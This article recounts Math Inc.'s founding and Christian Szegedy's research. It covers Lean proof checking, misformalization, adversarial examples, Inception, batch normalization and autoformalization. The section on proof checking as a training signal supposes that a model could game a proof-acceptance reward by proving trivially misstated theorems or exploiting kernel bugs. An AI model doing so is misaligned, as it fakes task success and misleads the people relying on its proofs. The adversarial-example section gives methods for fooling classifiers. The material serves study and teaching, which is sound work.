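# The founding of Math Inc. and Christian Szegedy's path to it from Google and xAI

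## Machine-checked mathematics and what Math Inc. does

Math Inc. is an American company, announced in September 2025, that builds AI to translate human mathematics into proofs a computer can check. One of the people behind it is Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who first became known for neural networks that recognize images. According to the notes to The Information Bottleneck's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026), a podcast interview with Szegedy, he made the move because he thinks machine-checked proof is the missing piece for trustworthy AI, since people could rely on a proof without reading it. How reasonable that hope is depends on what a proof checker does and on the step before it, in which a person or a program turns ordinary mathematical writing into code.

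### Formal proofs, Lean and Mathlib

A proof in a journal is written for other specialists. It skips steps that the author expects them to fill in, and a few referees decide whether it convinces them. A formal proof leaves no steps to fill in, and its author, human or machine, writes it in a computer language so that a program can check every step, down to what the mathematician Thomas Hales calls "the foundations of math and the fundamental rules of logic". Hales (2026) points out in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory check the proof by hand, but the number of steps makes a computer the only practical choice.

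Of the several languages for writing machine-checked proofs, Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. A Lean user writes a statement and then a proof of it, often with the help of small programs that fill in routine steps. Lean turns this into one fully spelled-out proof, and a small component called the kernel checks that each step follows from a fixed set of rules. The check is the same whether a person or a program wrote the proof. Authors can mark a gap with the placeholder "sorry" and fill it later. A finished proof must contain no "sorry" and no extra axioms.

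When the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms, provided the kernel works. The kernel is software, and it has had bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a programming mistake let through a false "disproof" of a well-known conjecture in July 2026; the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check the same proof with several independent programs. One of them comes with a formal proof of consistency, although that proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). An error would have to get past all of these kernels at once, so kernel bugs are the smaller of the worries about Lean.

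Most proofs build on earlier results rather than starting from the axioms. In Lean, those results mostly come from Mathlib, the shared library of formalized mathematics, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. By October 2026, on Hales's figures, it held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, written by more than 700 contributors. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and some research topics. Large gaps remain. For example, Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic simple groups, 26 exceptional objects in algebra that any full statement of the classification of finite simple groups has to define. Anyone who formalizes a theorem in a thinly covered area must first write the missing definitions, which have not gone through Mathlib's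 review.

### Translating the statement and translating the proof

Autoformalization means using AI to translate human-written mathematics into formal statements and proofs. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* divides this into two tasks: turning the theorem as a mathematician would phrase it into a formal statement, and finding a formal proof of that statement. Mistakes are much easier to catch in the second task, because the kernel rejects every faulty proof. The kernel has no access to what the mathematician meant, however, and *SemantEq* (2026), a paper on comparing formal statements, notes that the kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the informal one.

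Some mistranslations are discovered quickly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret claims of Lean verification, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 refutes it. The code still compiles because it only defines a statement, but no proof of that statement will compile, and anyone who tries to write one will soon discover the error.

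A statement that is true and wrong is harder to catch. Jason Rute gave a small example in September 2025 on the Lean community's discussion forum, in the thread *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (2025). Suppose that a proof needs the fact that one half is less than one, and that an AI system formalizes it as:

`theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num`

The part before `:=` is the statement, and `norm_num` is a routine that does arithmetic. The line doesn't specify what kind of numbers these are, so Lean treats them as natural numbers, and division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down to a whole number. This makes 1/2 equal to 0, so the line states that 0 < 1. The routine confirms this, and the kernel accepts the proof. To state the intended claim, the system should have written `(1/2 : ℝ) < 1`, where ℝ stands for the real numbers. The proof succeeds despite the mistake because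 the statement is true under both readings. If the fact had been 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, the same mistake would have produced 0 + 0 = 1, and the failed proof would have revealed it.

This is a misformalization, a formal statement that the computer accepts but that does not express what the author meant. For example, a later proof that 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … converges would require the real number 1/2 to be less than 1. The lemma can't be used there because it is about the natural numbers 0 and 1.

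The same slip happened in a real project four months later. Tao (2026) reports in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* that an inequality in a number theory project used natural-number division instead of the intended real division. As a result, *n*^(3/2) became *n*¹ in Lean, which for *n* = 100 gives 100 instead of 1,000. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system quickly proved the wrong inequality. Terence Tao took the blame for not reviewing the AI-written statement carefully enough; it had passed Lean's checks and "looked" right. He thought a human formalizer might have noticed that the proof was suspiciously easy.

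Tao also thought that the error would eventually have surfaced when someone tried to use the inequality elsewhere in the project. This seems right for lemmas in the middle of a proof. If a misstated lemma can't support the later steps, they fail; if they succeed anyway, the kernel has checked them too, so the final theorem is still proved. But no later steps test the final theorem's own statement, so a person has to read it. Automated filters help only in part. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), a paper on certifying that formal and informal statements agree, observes that some existing checks catch false statements but cannot distinguish the intended statement from a different one that is also true.

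The reading may take a competent person a minute if the theorem is built from Mathlib's definitions, but it can also be serious work. In November 2026, according to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depended on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that no human was then known to have checked carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof exists. That is a fair inference, since a wrong definition will often make a hard theorem false and therefore unprovable, but Rute's example shows that it doesn't always.

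A valid Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem does not show that the paper's own proof is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 for *x* ≥ −1, with a wrong proof that factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the code compiled would not have known that the written proof was wrong. This matters for a company that wants to translate whole papers and books, because checking a theorem is much easier than checking the text.

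### Blueprints and the cost of doing it by hand

Before AI could do much of this work, people did it slowly. By Hales's account, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. That is roughly a hundred lines per person per working day. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* explains that formal languages allow no variation in wording and require an exact definition for every term and reference. A remark that an expert reads in seconds can become a dozen small claims, each with conditions to verify. According to a Topos Institute slide deck (2026), the cost of extending such efforts across the mathematical literature is prohibitive.

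Teams usually organize formalization work with a blueprint, a detailed plan that breaks a proof into small steps. It lists the definitions and lemmas in ordinary mathematical language and records which depend on which, forming a graph that runs from elementary facts to the main theorem. Because the blueprint gives each lemma's exact assumptions and conclusion, someone can formalize one lemma without understanding the rest of the proof. In 2025, a team that had set out to formalize a proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions posted its subtasks online, and volunteers could reserve one each.

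A blueprint can direct an AI system in much the same way. Auguste Poiroux, who helped launch Math Inc., wrote on the forum that the company used one "as an interface to guide Gauss", its autoformalization agent. People wrote the plan, and when the agent got stuck, a mathematician added intermediate steps. Poiroux also confirmed that misformalized lemmas like Rute's had turned up a few times; the agent skipped some and used others. So people still do much of the mathematical work when an agent follows a blueprint, and any claim that an AI formalized a theorem should include how finely someone had divided the proof beforehand.

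Taylor writes that autoformalizing a paper was far from trivial in February 2026 and the code was very poor, but that over the next nine months it became significantly easier for anyone with access to a leading AI model. Taylor and a co-author formalized two of their papers in Lean within a month of starting. After about ten hours of classes, Taylor could check with confidence that the formalizations were correct. The mathematician's remaining work is increasingly to read the formalization. *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, notes that a Lean certificate "does not say that the statement means what you think it means".

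### Proof checking as a training signal

Math Inc. also uses the checker to train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, or reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring is often the bottleneck. Human graders of ordinary written proofs are slow and expensive. A second AI model can grade the proofs instead, but the first model then learns the grader's blind spots. A Lean proof can be scored 1 if the kernel accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. One of the new kernels checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so grading takes very little time compared with writing the proof.

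Math Inc. makes this argument in its vision statement, saying that verified proofs "double as clear reward signals for reinforcement learning". Each new proof also enlarges the library that later attempts can draw on, so the company expects the agents and the library to improve together. The idea had some support before the company existed. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on Mathlib, according to the Lean project's website, and the system reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

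But the reward has the same limits as the checker. A model scored only on accepted proofs gets as much for 0 < 1 as for the intended fact about one half, and 0 < 1 is at least as easy to prove. Some developers add a score for faithfulness to the original text, with a language model as the judge. *SemantEq* points out that the quality of the judge then limits the quality of the system, which brings back the fallible grader that Lean was supposed to replace. A model might also learn to exploit a bug in the kernel. Joachim Breitner, who built one of the new kernels, regards that worry as theoretical so far in *Riemann con leche* (2026), because he had not seen an AI agent try it without instructions to do so.

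### Some neural-network vocabulary

In Szegedy's earlier field, labelled photographs also provided a convenient training signal. An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". If people have already labelled the pictures, a computer can grade the classifier automatically by comparing its scores with the labels.

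A neural network classifies in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the results through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. With that function, a layer turns an input *x* into max(0, *Wx* + *b*), where *W* is the table of weights and *b* is a list of constants. The next layer takes that output as its input. The first layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to larger shapes.

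Connecting every input to every output is wasteful for images. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a layer that connected them all to 1,000 outputs would need about 150 million weights. A convolution instead slides one small grid of weights across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. A 3 by 3 grid over three colour channels has 27 weights and detects the same pattern anywhere in the picture. A convolutional layer applies many such grids in parallel.

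Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values and uses a loss *L*, a number that measures how wrong the network is. A common choice is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 if *p* is 0.9, and about 4.6 if *p* is 0.01. Gradient descent uses calculus to find how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing *w* with *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step. This repeats over many small batches of pictures.

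Researchers test the finished network on pictures left out of its training. One standard measure is the top-5 error, the share of test pictures for which the correct label is not among the network's five highest-scoring guesses. A network that ranks "husky" first and "malamute" third for a picture of a malamute is wrong on its first guess but correct by the top-5 measure. This leniency makes sense when there are a thousand categories, some nearly indistinguishable, and when a photograph shows several objects but has only one label.

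## Szegedy's research at Google, from image recognition to theorem proving

Szegedy holds a PhD in mathematics and used to work on mathematical methods for chip design, according to *Christian Szegedy*, his guest profile from the TWIML AI podcast. The profile credits him with adversarial examples, the Inception network and batch normalization. All three came from joint papers, with two to nine authors each.

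### Adversarial examples

If a classifier does well on test pictures, one would expect its answer to stay the same when the pixels change too little for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that this expectation fails badly. Szegedy's co-authors were Wojciech Zaremba, Ilya Sutskever, Joan Bruna, Dumitru Erhan, Ian Goodfellow and Rob Fergus. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a picture a wrong label of their choice. Let *x* be the picture, a list of *n* pixel values between 0 and 1, let *f* be the classifier, and let *l* be the wrong label. The problem is to find the change *r* that

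minimizes ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

Here ‖*r*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the last condition ensures that the result is a valid picture. An exact solution is hard to compute, so the team minimized *c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*) and searched for a suitable constant *c*. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes step by step to lower the loss for the wrong label.

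The search succeeded for every picture they tried on every network they studied. They altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet, the network design that won the main image recognition contest of 2012, labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, distortions of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Even when random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable to people, the network still got 51% of them right.

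Changes computed for one network also fooled others, and did so much more often when the changes were slightly larger. To test this, the team split the 60,000 MNIST training pictures into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Adversarial examples made for the first network produced 5.9% errors in the second, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the team enlarged the distortions to 0.1, the error rates were 43% and 2.7%. This matters for security because an attacker without access to a system could prepare the pictures on a network of their own.

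The team guessed that adversarial examples were extremely rare but lay close to almost every picture, just as rational numbers lie close to every real number. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Adding a change *η* to an input *x* shifts a weighted sum *w*·*x* by *w*·*η*. If no pixel may change by more than *ε*, the largest increase comes from adding *ε* where the weight is positive and subtracting *ε* where the weight is negative. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the sum grows by *εmn*.

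That product can be large even when *ε* is tiny. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, with its 150,528 inputs, *ε* = 0.007 and *m* = 0.01 move the sum by about 10.5. If the signs of the changes were random, most of them would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.03. Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy argued that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same trick to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method changes the picture by

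*η* = *ε* sign(∇ₓ*J*),

where ∇ₓ*J* lists how the loss *J* would respond to a small increase in each pixel. This takes one gradient calculation instead of a long search. With *ε* = 0.25 on MNIST, a change that leaves the digits easy for people to read, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training a network of the same kind on such examples lowered the error rate to 17.9%. When that network was wrong, however, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

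The success of the method made the linear explanation popular, but later measurements were evidence against it. In many networks, the output is exactly linear within each region of possible inputs and bends at the borders. If near-linearity were the cause, a picture and its adversarial version should usually lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This weakens the explanation more than the method, since a step along the gradient can raise the loss even if the function bends on the way.

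### Inception and the cost of a layer

Szegedy also worked on making classifiers better, which was usually done by making them bigger. Bigger networks need much more computation, since doubling the number of filters in two successive convolutional layers roughly quadruples the computation between them. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) presented a network that could grow while using no more than about 1.5 billion multiplications and additions per picture. Szegedy wrote the paper with Wei Liu, Yangqing Jia, Pierre Sermanet, Scott Reed, Dragomir Anguelov, Dumitru Erhan, Vincent Vanhoucke and Andrew Rabinovich.

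Their building block, the Inception module, handles patterns of several sizes at once. It applies 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 convolutions to the same input, along with a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, then stacks the outputs and passes them on. Each filter produces a map of the picture, called a channel, and by the middle of a network there may be hundreds of channels. A 5 by 5 filter has to cover all of them, which takes a lot of computation.

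The remedy was to put a 1 by 1 convolution in front. Such a filter covers only one position, so it detects no shapes, but it can combine many channels into a few. The first module in the network shows the saving. Its input is a 28 by 28 grid with 192 channels, and its 5 by 5 branch has 32 output channels. Without the extra step, that branch would need

28 × 28 × 32 × (5 × 5 × 192) ≈ 120.4 million multiplications.

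The design first reduces the 192 channels to 16, which takes 28 × 28 × 16 × 192 ≈ 2.4 million multiplications. The 5 by 5 filters then need 28 × 28 × 32 × (5 × 5 × 16) ≈ 10.0 million. The total is about 12.4 million, roughly a tenth of the number needed without the reduction. Because the reduction can discard information, Szegedy and his coauthors applied it only where the computation would otherwise grow too much.

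The resulting network, GoogLeNet, had 22 layers and a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. The team entered it in the 2014 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. GoogLeNet came first with a top-5 error of 6.67%, ahead of the runner-up's 7.32%. The 2012 winner, trained without outside data, had an error of 16.4%.

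A single GoogLeNet making one prediction per picture, however, had an error rate of 10.07%. The contest entry averaged 1,008 predictions per picture, from seven networks applied to 144 crops each, which removed about a third of the errors. The design was efficient, but the winning procedure required too much computation to be practical on a phone.

Inception began as a case study by Szegedy, who wanted to approximate the kind of sparse network suggested by a theorem of Sanjeev Arora and colleagues. A sparse network omits most possible connections, so it needs less arithmetic in principle, but it runs slowly on ordinary hardware. Inception modules imitate the sparse structure with small dense blocks. Szegedy and colleagues warned that the network's success did not show that this reasoning was right.

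### Batch normalization and the dispute over why it works

In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) proposed a change to neural network training that soon became standard. Later experiments contradicted their explanation of why it worked.

The method rescales the numbers inside a network while it trains. For each training batch, every unit produces one value per picture (or many, in a convolutional layer). Batch normalization computes the mean *μ* and variance *σ*² of those values and replaces each value *x* with *y*, where

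*x̂* = (*x* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *ε*) and *y* = *γx̂* + *β*.

In this formula *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts *γ* and *β* along with the weights, so the network can restore the original scale if that works better. If a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for a batch of four pictures, the mean and variance are both 5, and the normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The values 20, 40, 60 and 80 would give the same result. Multiplying all the weights of a layer by ten therefore leaves its normalized output unchanged, and large training steps are less likely to make the numbers grow out of control. After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics, so the label for one picture does not depend on the others in its batch.

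Sergey Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on a variant of Inception. They counted the training steps that each version needed to label 72.2% of the validation pictures correctly on the first guess:

| Version | Steps to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Batch normalization, 5 times the learning rate, other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
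| Batch normalization, 30 times the learning rate, other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The headline claim of 14 times fewer steps comes from the third row. Batch normalization alone cut the number by a factor of about 2.3. It also explains some of the remaining reduction, because the original network broke down completely at five times its usual learning rate. But the faster versions had other changes too, such as dropping some older techniques and shuffling the training pictures more thoroughly, and the table doesn't separate these effects. According to kyscg (2025), in *BatchNorm ten years on*, a blog post on a later talk by Ioffe, the training time fell from thirty days to fifteen and then, with higher learning rates, to three. An ensemble of six networks reached a top-5 test error of 4.82%, slightly below the previous best of 4.94% and also below the estimated error of human raters.

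Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalization worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as training changes the weights of earlier layers. The layer must keep adapting to this shift, so it could learn faster if normalization held the mean and variance of its inputs steady. As evidence, they showed that the inputs to a unit in a small digit-recognition network were much more stable with batch normalization than without it.

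In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Mądry tested whether batch normalization speeds up training by making the inputs to each layer more stable. They added random noise after the normalization layers and changed its mean and variance at every step, which brought back the instability the method was supposed to remove. If stability were the reason for the speed-up, most of the benefit should have disappeared. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one, and better than a network without normalization, even though its inputs were less stable than the unnormalized network's. The same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

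They also tried a definition of the shift closer to what training does. For each layer, they compared the gradient before and after an update to all the layers below it. A large difference means that the lower layers have changed the optimization problem for that layer. Networks with batch normalization often had no less shift by this measure than networks without it, and sometimes had more, but they still reached higher accuracy.

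Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights move. The gradient then stays reliable over a longer distance, which allows larger steps. They found that batch normalization made gradients early in training nearly two orders of magnitude more predictable. Other ways of normalizing gave similar gains, even when they made the input distributions less stable. The noise experiment is hard to reconcile with the original account. The smoothness account has good support in the networks they measured, though their theory covers the simpler case of adding one normalization layer.

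Szegedy seems to have accepted the criticism. In their 2026 episode notes, the hosts of The Information Bottleneck say they discuss why he "no longer buys the original batch normalization story". The paper still won the Test of Time Award at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to Conference Intel's *Batch Normalization*. The award recognizes lasting usefulness, so the 2015 explanation didn't have to be correct. Ioffe gave the talk, and kyscg recounts that about halfway through he turned to the research for and against the various explanations.

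### From premise selection to autoformalization

Szegedy began working on automated reasoning in 2016. The motive given in the first mathematics paper is practical, since computer chips, transit systems and financial infrastructure depend on mathematics that people can rarely verify without automation. The notes to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) contrast language models' informal reasoning, which is open to error and subversion, with provably correct formal reasoning. That contrast makes adversarial examples look like a natural starting point too, although the paper gives the more practical motive.

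That paper was *DeepMath* (2016), by Alexander Alemi, François Chollet, Niklas Een, Geoffrey Irving, Szegedy and Josef Urban, who listed themselves alphabetically and declared their contributions equal. It addresses premise selection, the choice of which known facts to give a program that searches for proofs. The program needs enough facts to make a proof possible, but not so many that the number of combinations overwhelms the search.

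They used the Mizar library, which held 57,917 theorems that people had formalized. One neural network turned the theorem to be proved into a list of numbers, and another did the same for a candidate fact. A third network used both lists to estimate the probability that the fact would help prove the theorem. A conventional proof-search program tried the 16 highest-ranked facts, then the top 32, and so on up to 1,024.

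The best combination of networks led to proofs of 67.9% of about 2,700 held-out theorems, compared with 65.1% for an older method that relied on hand-designed features. When the program received only 16 facts, the rates were 30.5% and 24.6%. Both methods' rates are inflated because the test included only theorems that a program was already known to be able to prove. The networks and the older method succeeded on different theorems, so all the methods together reached 80.9%, which may be the more useful result. On theorems that no program had proved before, two of the networks led to 823 proofs.

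Alemi and colleagues already named two main bottlenecks, autoformalization and weak automated reasoning. They expected progress on one to help the other, since a good prover could filter out bad translations, and good translations would give provers more to learn from. Their experiments dealt only with reasoning.

In a 2020 talk, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, Szegedy reported results from DeepHOL, a system that chose proof steps in the formal language HOL Light. He had built it with Kshitij Bansal, Sarah Loos, Markus Rabe and others. A version that imitated human proofs proved 50% of the theorems, one that learned by reinforcement without any human proofs proved 56%, and a combination of the two approaches proved 60%. People still had to supply the theorems, even for the version that used no human proofs.

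Szegedy argued for autoformalization largely because a mathematics program needs theorems to practice on. A chess program can practice by playing against itself. A mathematics program can generate endless true statements, but nobody knows how to define which ones are interesting, and a system that developed its own concepts might produce mathematics that people could not understand. Human mathematics avoids both problems, but nearly all of it is written in ordinary language. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Szegedy (2020) therefore proposed that a system learn to translate it into formal statements and learn to prove them at the same time. A translator would suggest several formal versions of a statement, a prover would try to prove or refute each one, and the successes would become training data for both.

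Szegedy's 2019 draft of the paper lists ways this could fail. The initial translator might be too weak to start the loop, or get stuck producing statements that cannot be proved. It might master one area of mathematics but never transfer that skill to another. Or the filter might be too lenient, so that the system trains on its own mistranslations and gets steadily worse. Szegedy wanted to keep only translations that were correct and not trivial, but conceded that the criterion "not trivially correct" is "a bit fuzzy".

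Szegedy's argument that mathematics can lead to general intelligence relies on counting anything that can be specified precisely as mathematics. A system that can learn any area of mathematics could then also learn any science that someone has made precise. The argument depends heavily on that last condition, because making a messy subject precise is often the hard part. The draft nevertheless predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade. The published version, reproduced in the mailing-list post *Agda and machine learning* (mechvel, 2020), predicted that they would rival humans "in the coming years".

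*What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, an essay in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, asks whether there is just one human level and which humans Szegedy had in mind. This is a fair objection to the phrase, but the draft's standard is the best humans in the world, in most established areas of mathematics.

The translator was the most speculative part of Szegedy's proposal when he made it. Two years later, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang et al., 2022) found that general-purpose language models could already do some of the translation. Szegedy wrote the paper with six co-authors, including Yuhuai Wu, who later co-founded xAI with him. They showed OpenAI's Codex model a few competition problems translated into Isabelle, a formal language comparable to Lean, and then gave it new problems to translate. Of 150 translations they checked by hand, 38 (25.3%) were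 perfect.

The successes were surprising because Codex's training data contained so little relevant material. The largest library of Isabelle proofs made up less than 0.18% of the data, and almost no text paired ordinary mathematics with Isabelle code. Yet Codex correctly translated a 1987 Olympiad problem, which is to prove that no function on the non-negative integers satisfies *f*(*f*(*n*)) = *n* + 1987 for every *n*. Its translation assumed that such a function exists and set a contradiction as the goal to prove. Many of the failures came from not matching mathematical terms to the right Isabelle definitions. For a problem about a "linear function", Codex invented an Isabelle term that did not exist. After the team added an example about lines to the prompt, Codex translated the problem correctly.

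They then tested whether imperfect translations could still help a prover. Codex translated 3,908 problems, and 3,363 of the results were valid Isabelle code. An existing neural prover proved 782 of them. The team trained it on those proofs, and on the next attempt it proved 1,011. After a second round of training, it solved 35.2% of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems that people had formalized. It had solved 29.9% before the extra training, and the previous best result was 29.6%.

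Judging by the hand-checked sample, about three quarters of the translations were probably flawed, but the training still helped. This makes sense because a correct proof of the wrong statement still contains correct reasoning. Mistranslations therefore do less harm in training a prover than in checking whether a particular theorem is true.

The experiment covered only problem statements, mostly ones whose concepts Isabelle's libraries already defined. Codex confused different meanings of "product" when the team asked it to translate a standard theorem about products of compact spaces. Wu and colleagues wrote that whole theories, with their own definitions, would not fit in the few thousand words a language model could then handle at once, and that translating them would take new ideas.

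## From xAI to Morph Labs to Math Inc.

Szegedy left Google after more than twelve years to help start xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to the notes to The Flip Side's podcast interview *Chris Szegedy on Co-Founding xAI with Elon Musk* (2025). Fortune (2023) reported that Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with recruits from rivals such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A second Fortune (2023) article, three days later, put the early team at twelve people, including Musk.

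Little is public about what Szegedy did at xAI. In his conference keynote *The infrastructure for the singularity*, Jesse Han (2025) credited him with leading the work on code reasoning for Grok 3, one of xAI's language models. Han was introducing Szegedy as a new colleague, so he may have been generous with the credit. Code reasoning is closer to theorem proving than it sounds, since Lean proofs are also code.

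Szegedy left xAI in February 2025. In their notes to his interview, the hosts of The Information Bottleneck write that he left "to work on formal mathematics". The Flip Side covers his departure together with "verified superintelligence", a term for AI that exceeds human ability and provides checkable proofs of its outputs. Neither podcast's notes mention a quarrel, but short episode descriptions would be unlikely to include one.

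Szegedy was the second co-founder to leave xAI, after Kyle Kosic in mid-2024, judging by the departures listed in Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). By 28 March 2026, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026), most of them about a year after Szegedy.

### Morph Labs

In his keynote at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair, Han announced that Szegedy was joining Morph Labs as chief scientist. Han had founded the company after working at OpenAI, and in 2023 he introduced its Morph Prover, an openly released chat assistant for Lean users. He acknowledged that it made up lemmas and confused different versions of Lean, according to *Jesse Han*, a profile on AI Engineer's conference website.

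Morph Labs later turned to cloud computing for AI agents, programs that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps. Its main technology, Infinibranch, runs virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. It can save a machine's entire state, including its memory, and make working copies in a fraction of a second. An agent facing a choice can save the machine, try one option and go back if it fails, or several agents can try different options on separate copies. Han told the audience that this made all mistakes reversible, though restoring a saved copy undoes only changes inside the machine and can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

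In one of Han's demonstrations, several agents started from copies of the same saved machine and raced to start a server. One failed and another succeeded, leaving its machine ready for the next task. The method needs a test to determine which attempt succeeded. A test that checks only whether something answers at the right address would also pass a server that returns nonsense. When the task is to prove a lemma, each copy can try a different approach, and Lean's kernel provides a much stricter test.

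Han presented all this as a route to verified superintelligence. He traced the problem of AI alignment to the shortcomings of natural language. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people want, and he proposed a formal language in which a computer could check a model's outputs. Both this proposal and Szegedy's argument that mathematics can lead to general intelligence depend on making messy subjects precise. Szegedy's interview with The Flip Side has a segment on the limits of formalizing "cat detection", a good example from his earlier field. Nobody can define a picture of a cat in terms of pixels, so there is no theorem to prove about whether a classifier has recognized one.

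Han said the first model built on these ideas, Magi One, would arrive in early 2026. Morph Labs had an autoformalization result well before then.

### Trinity and the abc conjecture

Morph Labs' system Trinity debuted on 12 June 2025 in a talk by Bhavik Mehta, a Lean expert, at the Big Proof meeting. Trinity had formalized a theorem by the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn about the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory.

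The conjecture is about positive whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c* and no common factor. Let rad(*n*) be the product of the different primes that divide *n*, each taken once. For 1 + 8 = 9, the product *abc* is 72 = 2³ × 3², so rad(*abc*) = 2 × 3 = 6, which is smaller than *c*. For 3 + 4 = 7, *abc* is 84 = 2² × 3 × 7 and rad(*abc*) = 42, which is much larger than *c*. The second case is typical. According to the conjecture, for every *ε* > 0, only finitely many triples satisfy

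rad(*abc*) < *c*^(1−*ε*).

De Bruijn's theorem limits the number of these exceptions but doesn't show that there are only finitely many. In the form that Trinity proved, for every *ε* between 0 and 1/100 there is a constant *C* such that, for all large enough *N*, at most *C* × *N*^(2/3) exceptional triples have all three numbers between 1 and *N*. The bound also holds for larger *ε*, because an exception for a larger *ε* is also an exception for a smaller one.

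For *N* = 1,000,000, the bound is 10,000 × *C* exceptions out of roughly 300 billion triples without a common factor. The conjecture holds "almost always" in this sense. But *N*^(2/3) grows without limit, so the theorem still allows infinitely many exceptions, which the conjecture rules out.

The proof ran to 3,500 lines and took three weeks, according to *Autoformalization is Required for Sovereignty*, an Electric Sheep essay in which the investment firm Robot Ventures makes its case for Math Inc. Morph Labs called the formalization "completely machine-generated" in *The abc conjecture almost always*, the page that accompanies the code, and credited Trinity with all the statements, proofs and documentation. Morph Labs acknowledged on the same page that people had supplied the blueprint, and Lean users wanted to know how much of the work that represented.

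In the Lean forum thread *Autoformalization of the probabilistic abc-conjecture*, Srivatsa Srinivas (2025) asked how much "Ouija boarding" had gone into the formalization. Players on a Ouija board push the pointer themselves while it seems to move on its own, and people might similarly have edited the plan repeatedly until the system succeeded. Srinivas added that this could still be a valid way to formalize, since Lean checks the result.

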